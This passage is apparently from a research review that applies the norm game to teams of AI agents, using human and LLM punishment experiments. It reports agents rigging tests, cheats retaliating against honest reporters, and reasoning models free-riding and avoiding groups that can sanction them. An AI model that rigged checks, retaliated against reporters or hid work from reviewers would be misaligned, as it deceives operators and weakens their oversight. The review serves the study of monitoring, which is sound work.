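| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.10 | 100% |

The example team keeps some compliance only if temptation is below 6% per task. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 would move the team across that threshold, even though no agent had learned anything from punishment. However, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the outcome could be anything from 20% violators to a complete collapse of compliance.

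Gray Swan's figures are only a rough substitute for the rate *a*, because they measure how many runs involved cheating, while *a* measures how many agents turn from lasting honesty to lasting cheating. The benchmark may also offer more chances to cheat than a team's daily work does. A model that cheats less may report others less or react less to reports, so an operator who switches models has to repeat all four trials.

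## Experiments that vary the strength of punishment, in people and in AI agents

Several experiments have varied the punishment ratio (the target's loss divided by the punisher's). This ratio should affect two of the four rates in Kułakowski's model. A larger loss for the target should bring more violators back to compliance, which raises b, and a larger loss for the punisher should make more punishers stop, which raises c. A group should therefore lose the rule at low ratios and keep it at high ones. The threshold also depends on a and e, so we can't tell from the model alone whether it is at a ratio of 2 or 20.

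### In people, cooperation stops decaying at a ratio of about 2

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, had 120 people play a public goods game in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so contributing one cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but left the group 0.6 better off. A player earned 20 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything.

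Players then saw what each other had contributed and could pay to reduce each other's incomes. Each token spent on punishment took 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from the punished player, depending on the group. Some groups could not punish.

| Punishment ratio | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, second half | Groups that contributed more in the second half | Average income per round |
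|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0 of 6 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 0 of 6 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 3 of 6 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 6 of 6 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 6 of 6 | 28.1 |

At a ratio of 1, contributions fell in every group. At 2, they rose in half the groups and fell in the other half, so the average stayed roughly level. At 3 and 4, they rose in every group. In the last two rounds, 79% of players in groups without punishment contributed nothing, compared with 2% at a ratio of 3.

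Punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the person punished, so higher contributions don't always make a group richer. Nikiforakis and Normann found a significant gain in income only when each token spent on punishment took 3 or 4 tokens from the person punished. Even at 3 tokens, groups spent so much on punishment early on that their total earnings didn't catch up with those of groups without punishment until round seven.

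*The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (Egas and Riedl, 2008) varied the punisher's cost separately from the target's loss. People played six rounds in groups of three and never met the same person twice. A punishment cost the punisher 1 or 3 tokens and took 1 or 3 from the target, so the ratio of the target's loss to the punisher's cost was 1/3, 1 (in two versions) or 3. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) describes this design and reanalyses the data.

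Contributions were significantly higher only when punishers paid 1 token to take 3 from the target. When they paid 3 tokens to take 3, the target lost just as much, but contributions were no longer significantly higher. This supports the idea in the norm game that the cost to punishers matters as well as the harm to violators. The result doesn't show which rate changed, since a higher cost could make punishers stop sooner (raising c) or make fewer people start punishing (lowering e).

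Egas and Riedl also found that people earned least in the version where punishment promoted cooperation, whereas Nikiforakis and Normann's players earned more. The length of the games may explain part of the difference, because six rounds would also have been too few for Nikiforakis and Normann's groups to recover their early losses at a ratio of 3.

### People's contributions change more sharply than the basic model predicts

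Nikiforakis and Normann's results can also be used to roughly check the shape of the model's curve. Suppose that each token a player keeps counts as a violation, and that b rises in proportion to the ratio while the other rates stay the same. In the basic model, the share of violations is then a constant divided by the ratio. In the version where provocation fades as violations spread, z (1 − z) equals a constant divided by the ratio. For the table, both constants are set to match the second half of the game at a ratio of 3.

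| Punishment ratio | Share of tokens kept | Basic model | Model with fading provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 39% | 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 20% | 22%, or 100% after a bad start |
| 3 | 13% | 13% (fitted) | 13% (fitted) |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Both versions give about the right figure at a ratio of 4. At a ratio of 1, the basic version predicts that most tokens will go into the pot, but players kept two-thirds of them and their contributions were still falling. The fading version predicts this decline because it puts the threshold at about 1.4.

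At a ratio of 2, the fading version has two stable outcomes, and the six groups did differ widely. In the second half, two groups contributed 95% and 100% of their tokens, while the other four contributed between 19% and 57%. This looks more like a jump than a gradual change. But the comparison is only suggestive, because there were only six groups per ratio and groups of four are much too small for the mean-field equations to be reliable.

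Copying, which Kułakowski's equations leave out, could also make the change sharper. Bond found that in all five versions of Egas and Riedl's game, when one group member contributed an extra token, each of the others tended to contribute 0.11 to 0.16 tokens more in the next round. Decisions to keep tokens spread in the same way.

### People punish even when it doesn't pay

If selection by score decided who punished, the ratio would have to exceed the number of other players, n − 1. That threshold is 3 for Nikiforakis and Normann's groups of four and 2 for Egas and Riedl's groups of three, which is close to what they found. The match is probably a coincidence, because nobody in these experiments replaced low scorers with copies of high scorers. Provocation explains the punishment better than payoffs do, since 9 of the 24 players at a ratio of 4 still paid to punish someone in the final round,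 when no later contributions could repay them.

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20 players) and the punishment ratio (1 to 4). On average, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. With 20 players, selection by score would favour punishers only at a ratio above 19.

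The effect on earnings varied far more. Alsobay and colleagues scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 meant nobody contributed and 1 meant full cooperation. In a second set of experiments, which repeated each version 8 to 12 times, punishment lowered this score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

Whether players could talk to one another was the best predictor of how punishment affected earnings. The next five were whether tokens started in the pot or with the player, whether players had to contribute all or nothing, the number of rounds, whether players could see one another's earnings, and whether they could also reward one another. The punishment ratio wasn't among these six, but it varied only between 1 and 4, so it could still matter. An operator can't assume, though, that a ratio of 3 from Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment will work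 in a team with a different log, different tasks and different ways to communicate.

AI agents may also respond differently from people, as they did in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, where the option to punish slightly lowered contributions.

### Llama agents sharing a restaurant bill

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues varied the ratio with eight agents running Meta's Llama-3-70B. The agents ate in two groups of four and split each bill equally. Ordering the budget meal counted as cooperating and ordering the expensive one as defecting, because the other three paid for most of it. Agents could then scold one another, which lowered the scores of both the scolder and the agent being scolded.

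Each agent's prompt gave it one of four strategies:

- A cooperator-punisher always cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A moralist does the same and also punishes agents that fail to punish.
- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, then cooperates from then on without punishing others.

There were six runs of ten rounds, covering two starting mixes and three punishment settings.

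| Punishment ratio | Starting with 2 reluctant cooperators | Starting with 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the language model | Reluctant cooperators took over by round two | Reluctant cooperators took over |
| 3 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained | Only moralists remained |
| 6 | Only moralists remained | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained |

This looks like the threshold in the norm game, where defectors win when punishment is weak and lose when it is strong. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the penalties the language model chose itself were too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. But both of the stated ratios they tested were high enough to remove the defectors. They didn't test a low stated ratio, such as 1, so the runs can't show where a threshold lies.

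The prompts also fixed most of what the norm game is supposed to predict. After one punishment, a reluctant cooperator cooperated for good, whether it lost 3 points or 6, so the ratio couldn't change how violators reacted. No strategy included starting to punish after seeing a violation, so e was zero. Punishers had no instruction to stop when punishing lost them more points. The language model always chose the meal its strategy called for, so a short program following the same four rules would have made the same choices.

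Strategies spread through a copying rule written in code. After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent. The probability that it copied the other agent's strategy was 50% if their scores were equal, 73% if the other agent was one point ahead and 95% if it was three points ahead. The ratio could therefore affect the outcome through these scores even if it did not affect the language model's decisions, so the experiment tests selection by score, not the boundary b e = a c.

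Chance alone is unlikely to explain what happened to the defectors. If agents had copied one another at random, regardless of score, there would have been at most a 2% chance that reluctant cooperators would take over both runs without a stated ratio and vanish from the other four. Chance could explain which kind of punisher remained, however. Once nobody defected, moralists and cooperator-punishers scored the same, and agents with equal scores still switched strategy half the time. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues attribute the swings between the two to this randomness.

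The experiment is better evidence on the practical question of whether an operator can create committed punishers with a prompt. Agents told to punish defectors did so very reliably, which suggests that an operator can. The operator would still have to check this with a current model, over more than ten rounds, and in work where reporting a cheat competes with other instructions.

### Cheats that protect one another

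Horiguchi and colleagues had seven GPT-4 agents play the norm game, and ran ten discussions with agents whose boldness and vengefulness were both high. In two of these discussions, an honest agent punished a cheat, and another cheat then punished the honest agent. The agents' written reasoning shows that they were protecting others that used the same strategy. In two other discussions, groups made up mostly of cheats punished the punishers.

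Kułakowski's basic model assumes that only compliant agents punish, that they punish only violators, and that they stop because punishing leaves them worse off. If retaliation also makes punishers stop, at an extra rate r, the boundary becomes b e = a (c + r). The group with a = 1, b = 2, c = 0.6 and e = 1 settles at 30% violators without retaliation, but collapses once r reaches 1.4.

Retaliation can also create a second stable outcome, because a lone cheat may not dare to retaliate but a majority of cheats can do so freely. Suppose r is 1.5 times the square of the share of violators. When nearly everyone violates the rule, r is about 1.5, which is enough to keep the rule from recovering. A group that starts with few violators meets much less retaliation and settles at about 46% violators. If cheats are punishing reporters, an operator should therefore expect the team's starting conditions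 to matter, even if everyone can see everyone else's work. Hiding reporters' names might help, because a cheat can't retaliate against an agent it can't identify.

Axelrod's game doesn't predict the middling traits that these agents kept when they were selected by score. In a group of seven, selection favours punishers only if punishment takes more than 6 times as many points from the punished agent as from the punisher. Horiguchi and colleagues used a ratio of 4.5, so vengefulness should have declined. But one agent in each generation received a random new trait value, which moved each trait, on average, about 7% of the way back to the middle. The result is therefore weak evidence against Axelrod's prediction.

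In another version, each agent had a personality described in about ten words instead of numerical traits, and the language model rephrased the descriptions as they passed to the next generation. A large share of agents cheated in one of five trials, while cheats soon disappeared in two others. The starting personalities affected the outcome, but similar personalities could still lead to different strategies. An operator who describes agents' characters in prompts should therefore measure the agents' behavior instead of inferring it from the descriptions.

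### Three models with the same ratio and different results

The twelve-agent giving game comes from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). In each round, one agent in every pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice the amount given. In the version with punishment, an agent could also spend resources to destroy twice that amount of its partner's. Vallinder and Hughes ran each version five times with each model.

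| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the punishment option on final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose somewhat |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Changed little |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell substantially |

Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, or four or five times in the roughly 7,200 encounters that five runs of ten generations contain. That is too few to have reformed many violators. The possibility of punishment may have deterred violations, since the prompt told agents that others might punish them. The norm game has no such effect, because b changes behaviour only when someone punishes. Deterrence would instead appear as a lower temptation rate, and an operator who counted only actual punishments would miss it.

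Chance is another possible explanation. Even without punishment, cooperation among Claude agents grew in three runs, but not in the other two. In the first generation, agents gave away an average of between 50% and 54% of their resources in the three runs where cooperation grew, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation is bound to fail in a group that starts below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold, but they vary enough that a difference between two sets of five runs could easily arise by chance.

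The agents could also penalise one another without spending resources. They saw what a recipient had recently given, and could give less to one that had been stingy. Giving less saves the giver resources, so there is no second-order free-riding problem. Cooperation among Claude agents rose less when Vallinder and Hughes shortened the history that agents could see, which suggests that this information mattered. The norm game covers only punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff, so it may underestimate cooperation in teams where an agent can refuse to work with a cheat.

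*In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that the results of experiments like this one follow largely from the payoffs, because the prompt tells agents to maximise their resources. But all three models had the same payoffs and ratio, so their different results fit the norm game only if the rates differ between models. Vallinder and Hughes didn't measure the rates.

### Agents trained by trial and error

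Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights to increase its reward, so the agent can learn from its own results whether punishing others increases its reward. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that just adding a "punish" action to standard training methods often fails to produce cooperation. In one game, agents gained 1 point for any coin they picked up, and their partner lost 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. Under most of these methods, agents didn't learn to punish effectively, so they kept taking each other's coins.

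Researchers often solve this by building in a reason to punish. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that could see every punishment in their group. Each agent learned from these punishments which behaviour the group disapproved of, and was built with a motivation to punish that behaviour too. Norms then emerged. The designers supplied this motivation, which corresponds to provocation in the norm game, so the experiment doesn't show that it arises on its own.

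Rewarding agents for punishing can also make them punish too much. Tang and colleagues tried a method that gave agents extra reward for punishing in line with the group. In the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Similarly, an operator who rewards agents for each report they file could end up with agents that report honest work as well as violations.

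In Tang and colleagues' own method, each agent learns which actions by others harm it most, then uses a formula to decide when to punish. It starts by punishing every harmful action and punishes less often if punishment doesn't reduce those actions. They tested the method in a public goods game with five agents, varying both the fine and the punisher's cost between 0 and 1.4. An agent gained 0.4 by keeping its token, but the four others could each fine it, so a fine above 0.1 from each should in theory make contributing worthwhile.

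| Fine | Cost to the punisher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | Full cooperation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.4 | Cooperation failed |
| 0.3 or more | 0 to 1.4 | Full cooperation |

With a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 1.4, the ratio of fine to cost is only 0.21, yet all the agents cooperated. In people, cooperation decayed at a ratio of 1. The results differ because the formula makes these agents punish whatever the cost to themselves, as long as punishment works. They are close to committed punishers, so c is near zero and the rule survives once fines are large enough to change behaviour. For agents like these, an operator should compare the fine with the gain from cheating and give less weight to the ratio.

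Recognising which actions to punish mattered much more than knowing when to reduce punishment. In the coin game, the agents together earned 24.6 points with the full method, not counting fines and the cost of punishing, and almost the same when they never reduced their punishment. Without the part that recognises harmful actions, they earned 0.01 points. In the coding team, teaching reviewers to tell a rigged test from a genuine one could therefore help more than increasing the penalty.

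Practice at punishing may also help agents enforce rules. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster and colleagues studied agents that punished by aiming a beam at others, which took time away from earning rewards. They argued that "silly" rules, which do nothing for anyone's welfare, help because they give agents more chances to learn how to punish and what others punish. In a team where cheating is rare, a harmless rule about file names could give reviewers practice in reporting violations. Agents with fixed weights would benefit only if the reports stayed in their context or memory.

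### How well the experiments test the norm game

None of these researchers first measured a, b, c and e and then checked whether the group ended up where those rates predicted. So the experiments can test the direction of the norm game's predictions, but not its formula for the boundary.

| Experiment | Ratio | Outcome | Did the norm game predict it? | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
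| People in lasting groups (Nikiforakis and Normann) | 1 to 4 | Contributions fell at 1, held steady at 2 and rose at 3 and 4 | Yes, though the basic model predicts a more gradual change | Moderate: six small groups per ratio |
| People meeting strangers (Egas and Riedl) | 1/3, 1 and 3 | Contributions were significantly higher only at 3 | Yes, including the effect of the punisher's cost | Moderate: only six rounds |
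| People in 360 versions of the game (Alsobay and colleagues) | 1 to 4 | Contributions rose on average, but earnings rose or fell | Partly: it doesn't cover communication, the best predictor | Strong for people, but not designed to find a threshold |
| Llama-3-70B agents (Warnakulasuriya and colleagues) | Unstated, 3 and 6 | Defectors won with no stated ratio and lost at 3 and 6 | Yes, in direction | Very weak: prompts and a coded rule fixed most of the behaviour |
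| GPT-4 agents (Horiguchi and colleagues) | 4.5 | Traits stayed near the middle, and cheats punished punishers | No: Axelrod's game predicts declining vengefulness, and neither model includes retaliation | Weak: seven agents and frequent random changes |
| Three models in a giving game (Vallinder and Hughes) | 2 | Resources rose, fell or barely changed, depending on the model | Only if the rates differ between models | Weak: five runs per version and unmeasured rates |
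| Trained agents with a punishment formula (Tang and colleagues) | Many, from 0 upwards | Full cooperation with fines of 0.3 or more at any cost tested | Yes, for agents that punish whatever it costs | Moderate: many settings, but a formula chose when to punish |

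## Agents that do not punish or do not react to punishment

The boundary b e = a c depends on the product of b and e, so if either rate is close to zero, the group collapses unless temptation is also close to zero. In the example team, which had a ratio of 2.0, the rule survives only if more than 2.5% of compliers start reporting after they see an unpunished cheat and more than 15% of violators return to honest work after a report. Each threshold assumes that the team's other rates stay the same.

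We can tell from a trial that a rate is too low to prevent collapse, even though no trial can prove that it is exactly zero. If none of 400 compliers start reporting, the true share is very probably below 0.75%. This limit is 3 divided by the number of agents, and it assumes that the agents act independently. The example team's ratio would then be at most 0.3, far inside the collapse phase.

| What goes wrong | What the data show | Effect on the formula |
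|---|---|---|
| Agents see cheating and do nothing | Planted cheats go unreported | e is near zero |
| Violators ignore punishment | They cheat as often after a report as after an unreported cheat | b is near zero |
| Agents punish compliers | Honest work draws reports too | b falls, and a may in effect rise |
| Violators avoid punishers | Cheating is concentrated where nobody can punish it | The meeting frequency f falls |
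| Agents have no wish to cheat | No cheating, even where it pays and nobody punishes | a is near zero, so the rule needs no punishment |

### Silence in the log

If a log shows no punishment, the agents may be unwilling to punish or may have had nothing to punish. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of four agents play a ten-round public goods game in which each point spent on punishment took three from the target. Agents running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B never punished. Without the punishment option, the Qwen3-8B agents contributed everything they had in both the first and the last round, and the Qwen3-14B agents contributed half. Adding the option did not change either model's contributions. Because the agents behaved so uniformly, there was probably nobody to punish, so an operator should add some agents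 that cheat before concluding that e is zero.

*Internal vs. External* tests whether agents would choose peer punishment if they wrote their own rules. Groups of six agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, started without rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group decided by majority vote. In 30 runs, no group proposed that agents should pay to punish one another. In 29 of them, the agents adopted administrative penalties, such as an automatic cut in a low contributor's share. The software did not enforce these penalties, so the agents read the rule and decided whether to follow it.

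The figure of 30 overstates the evidence, because only the ten runs of a public goods game offered ordinary costly punishment. Ten others were of a trading game with no action for punishing anyone, and ten took place on a grid where agents could attack or steal. In the public goods game, an overseer removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, so paying to punish moved an agent closer to elimination. Refusing to punish may therefore reflect the game more than the model.

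The agents spent nothing on punishment in any of the 120 runs of the public goods game, with or without rules, so b e was zero. They may have had little or no opportunity to punish, because the description of the game lists one action per round and makes contributing compulsory.

Peer punishment did emerge from an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the rules and kept those that scored well. The best rules it found for the public goods game required agents to contribute all ten tokens, spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less in the previous round, and announce that they would contribute fully. Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on a stability scale that reached at most about 0.6, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.336 for groups with none.

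*Internal vs. External* attributes much of this gap to punishment. But the agents never used the punishment rule, so the threat of punishment may have been enough to make them contribute, or they may have just obeyed the order to contribute. In the second case, the rules lowered a but did not change b or e. Running the same rules without the punishment clause would distinguish between the two explanations. When the experimenters changed the game so that every token in the pot lost a quarter of its value, the agents kept contributing and scored worse than groups with no rules.

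### Punishment that changes nothing

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* provides the fullest comparison of punishment in people and in agents. It uses six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played Nikiforakis and Normann's ten-round game, with 20 tokens per agent each round, both with and without the option to punish at a ratio of 3.

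| Player | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment for each extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | – |

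People started from a much lower level, so they had more room to improve. But the agents could have improved by 4 to 12 tokens, and they got worse at every size. The smallest drops could be due to chance, since the comparison includes no margins of error.

The agents' prompts, which the paper reproduces, never state that an agent has been punished, so the results don't establish that b is zero for these models. The history lists what each player contributed and what the agent earned. At best, an agent could have inferred a punishment from unexpectedly low earnings. An operator can easily leave out the same information. If a coding agent's credit drops and no message connects the drop to the rigged test, the agent has no reason to stop rigging tests.

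*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on b. It reports a similar game, run with four language models and 268 combinations of model and prompt wording. Agents that had just been punished contributed no more in the next period than agents that had not. The punished and unpunished agents probably started from similar levels, because agents punished high contributors about as often as low ones. It is therefore unlikely that punished agents started lower, raised their contributions and only caught up with the rest.

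They also added a sentence to every agent's profile saying it was willing to pay to make a point. Punishments rose from 6.7 to 22.3 per game. The share of decisions in which agents contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points, while the average contribution rose by about 1.5 credits out of 20. So a prompt can make agents punish, but tripling the punishments barely changed how often agents complied. In the formula, the higher e is multiplied by a b close to zero. The average contribution may have risen in direct response to the added sentence rather than to the punishments. In another of their games, which had no punishment, added sentences changed contributions in the first period, before the agents had seen anyone else's behaviour.

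Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, in one case by more than half of what an agent could spend. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishing. Punishment may have driven contributions down, or falling contributions may have given the agents more to punish. Most of these models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so neither this experiment nor the one with Qwen 2.5 shows how the strongest models of 2026 react.

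*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* proposes that agents do not react because a model recognises the type of game, picks a way of playing that it associates with that type, and keeps to it. ("Level-k" refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons about the others.) When people play without punishment, their contributions fall by 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the agents' contributions rose slightly at every model size. The 32B model did not adjust to the others' contributions as the rounds went by, but when told in its prompt how much the others would contribute, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token of theirs, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

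A completely static agent never gives in to temptation, reforms, stops punishing or starts punishing, so all four rates are zero. Both b e and a c are then zero, their ratio is undefined, and the group stays wherever it started. An operator who sees only a low, steady level of cheating can't tell whether the group is static or has a working norm. The operator can find out by starting the team from a bad log, because only a group with a working norm recovers.

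### Punishing the agents that keep the rule

The last column of the table above shows whom the Qwen 2.5 agents punished. A positive number means that the agents punished higher contributors more, as they did at 1.5B, 7B and 14B. At 32B they punished low contributors more, and at the other two sizes the amount contributed had almost no effect on punishment.

Revenge doesn't explain why the agents punished cooperators. People sometimes punish cooperators too, and one explanation is that free-riders are taking revenge on cooperators who punished them. Among the agents, however, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next stayed between −0.13 and 0.12. The 1.5B and 14B agents also singled out high contributors for punishment in the first round, before there was any punishment to avenge. Horiguchi's cheats, by contrast, punished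 agents that had punished cheating.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* treats this as a secondary finding that needs replication. The pattern changed direction between model sizes and shifted substantially when the prompt said "deduction", "fee" or "points" instead of "punishment". The program that read the agents' answers also recorded no punishment whenever it couldn't interpret an answer, so the agents probably punished more than was recorded.

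Liu and colleagues found that 52% of punishment went to agents that contributed at least their group's average. Since roughly half of a group is usually at or above the average, random targeting would have produced about the same figure.

Misdirected punishment weakens a norm because it leaves less punishment for violators. Suppose punishers can give out a fixed amount of punishment and direct half of it at compliers. Violators then receive half as much, so b is halved. In the group with a = 1, b = 2, c = 0.6 and e = 1, b falls to 1 and the share of violators rises from 30% to 60%.

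Some of the punished compliers may also give up on the rule. If compliers that meet punishers turn into violators at a rate s, the first equation gains a term:

dz/dt = a x + s x y − b z y

The second equation stays the same, and the group comes to rest at

z = (a c + k) / (b e + k), where k = s c e / (c + e)

With b = 1 and s = 1, this gives 71% violators. The boundary remains b e = a c, because near collapse compliers and punishers are so rare that they hardly ever meet. So the lower b can cause a collapse, while the discouraged compliers only weaken a norm that survives. In the coding team, an operator can check for both effects by counting reports against honest submissions and tracking what the agents that submitted them do next.

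### Agents that leave the group that can punish them

In the experiments so far, violators couldn't avoid punishers, but in *Corrupted by Reasoning* they could. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions. Each agent then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. Members of the sanctioning group could spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one.

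The experiment compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, an agent is free-riding if it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier experiment) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Close to 0% by the end |
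| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning, one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
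| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The ordinary models contributed more, but punishment can't be the reason, because they hardly used it. In single runs with Llama-3.3-70B, average contributions stayed between 18.5 and 18.8 tokens when punishing cost the punisher as much as it took from the target. For these models, a was low from the start, and b e had little effect on the outcome.

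The reasoning models were more inclined to free-ride than the ordinary models, but most of them also punished more relative to rewards, so less willingness to punish does not explain their failure. o1-mini mostly stayed in the group where nobody could punish it, and its written explanations included the claim that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. In the original human experiment, by contrast, many people first chose the group without sanctions and later moved to the one with them.

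Leaving reduces f, the number of teammates that notice when an agent cheats, and the ratio of b e to a c falls in proportion. If cheating agents in the example team put only 28% of their work where reviewers could see it, the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 0.56 and the rule would collapse. An operator should therefore check whether agents can choose their reviewers or put work where no one reviews it.

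All these models date from 2024 or January 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the choice between two groups with models from 2026, so it is unknown whether newer reasoning models would also leave.

### When agents have no temptation to cheat

If training has removed the temptation to break a rule, a is zero and no complier ever becomes a violator. The equation for violators becomes dz/dt = −b z y, so their number can't grow. A team that starts out honest stays honest even if b and e are zero, and the norm game's prediction of collapse doesn't apply to it.

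Some recent models come close to this in at least one game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and ten rounds to fill a shared pot. If the pot ended below 120 units, a disaster might destroy everything the agents had kept. The agents could not punish each other. When the risk of disaster was zero, contributing cost an agent money and helped no one, yet four of the five models still contributed, and three of them gave close to 20 units per agent, an equal share of the target.

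| Model | Contribution at zero risk | With neutral wording | When told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

As the last column shows, adding one statement about the agent's goal removed most of the contributions from three of the four models that had been contributing. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues told agents to take whichever option left them the most credits, the agents contributed in about 6% of decisions, down from 85%. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-8B agents went from always cooperating to never cooperating when the prompt gave them a self-interested personality. Temptation depends on both the model and its instructions, so an operator who measures a =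 0 with one prompt has to measure it again after adding a line such as "pass the tests at all costs".

An agent's behavior can also change during a task. Qwen3-235B typically contributed steadily for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the tenth. Six Gemini agents always filled the pot, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent filled it in only 11 of 30 games. Peer punishment wouldn't have helped much there, because it would have come after the last round.

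An operator also can't reliably tell how agents will act by questioning them, and has to observe them when cheating has the higher payoff. Three of the models could mostly identify which of two strategies had the higher payoff at a given level of risk, but they contributed nearly the same amount whichever it was.

Selection by score can restore the temptation to contribute less. Huynh and colleagues used the results of their mixed games to simulate agents that copy whichever models earned more. In a population of six, this favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups filled the pot 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

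Temptation doesn't have to be zero if regularly clearing the agents' contexts returns violators to compliance. If nobody punishes, the share of violators settles at a / (a + d), where a is the temptation rate per task and d is the rate of clearing per task. With clearing every 50 tasks on average, d is 0.02. A temptation rate of 0.1% then gives about 5% violators, which many operators could accept. A rate of 0.8% gives 29%, and the example team's rate of 3% gives 60%.

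In his 1986 paper, Axelrod discusses the human counterpart, internalised norms. Someone who has internalised a norm finds it painful to break even when they would otherwise gain by doing so, which makes the temptation payoff T negative. If everyone is like this, nobody has a reason to break the rule. Axelrod thought that everyone in a group rarely internalises a norm this strongly. He warned that even if most members felt little temptation, the norm could still fail if nobody had a reason to punish the rest, so internalisation might also have to make people enjoy punishing violators. He left open how many members must internalise a norm before it becomes stable.

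Kułakowski's basic model gives an answer for its own assumptions. Let a share q of the group have no temptation, but let these agents start and stop punishing like everyone else. In the long run, a share e / (c + e) of them are punishing at any time, even if all the other agents violate. The group comes to rest where

a c (1 − q − z) = b e z (1 − z)

| Agents without temptation (q) | Violators if e = 0 | Violators if b e = a c | Violators if b e = 2 a c |
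|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 19% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 3% |

When e is zero, the untempted agents keep the rule but have no effect on anyone else. When they react to violations, they work much like committed punishers. If they make up a quarter of the group, compliance at the boundary reaches 50%, where it would otherwise collapse completely. This supports Axelrod's suspicion that readiness to punish matters as well as low temptation. In a team that mixes models, an honest model that also reports cheating is therefore considerably more useful than one that doesn't.

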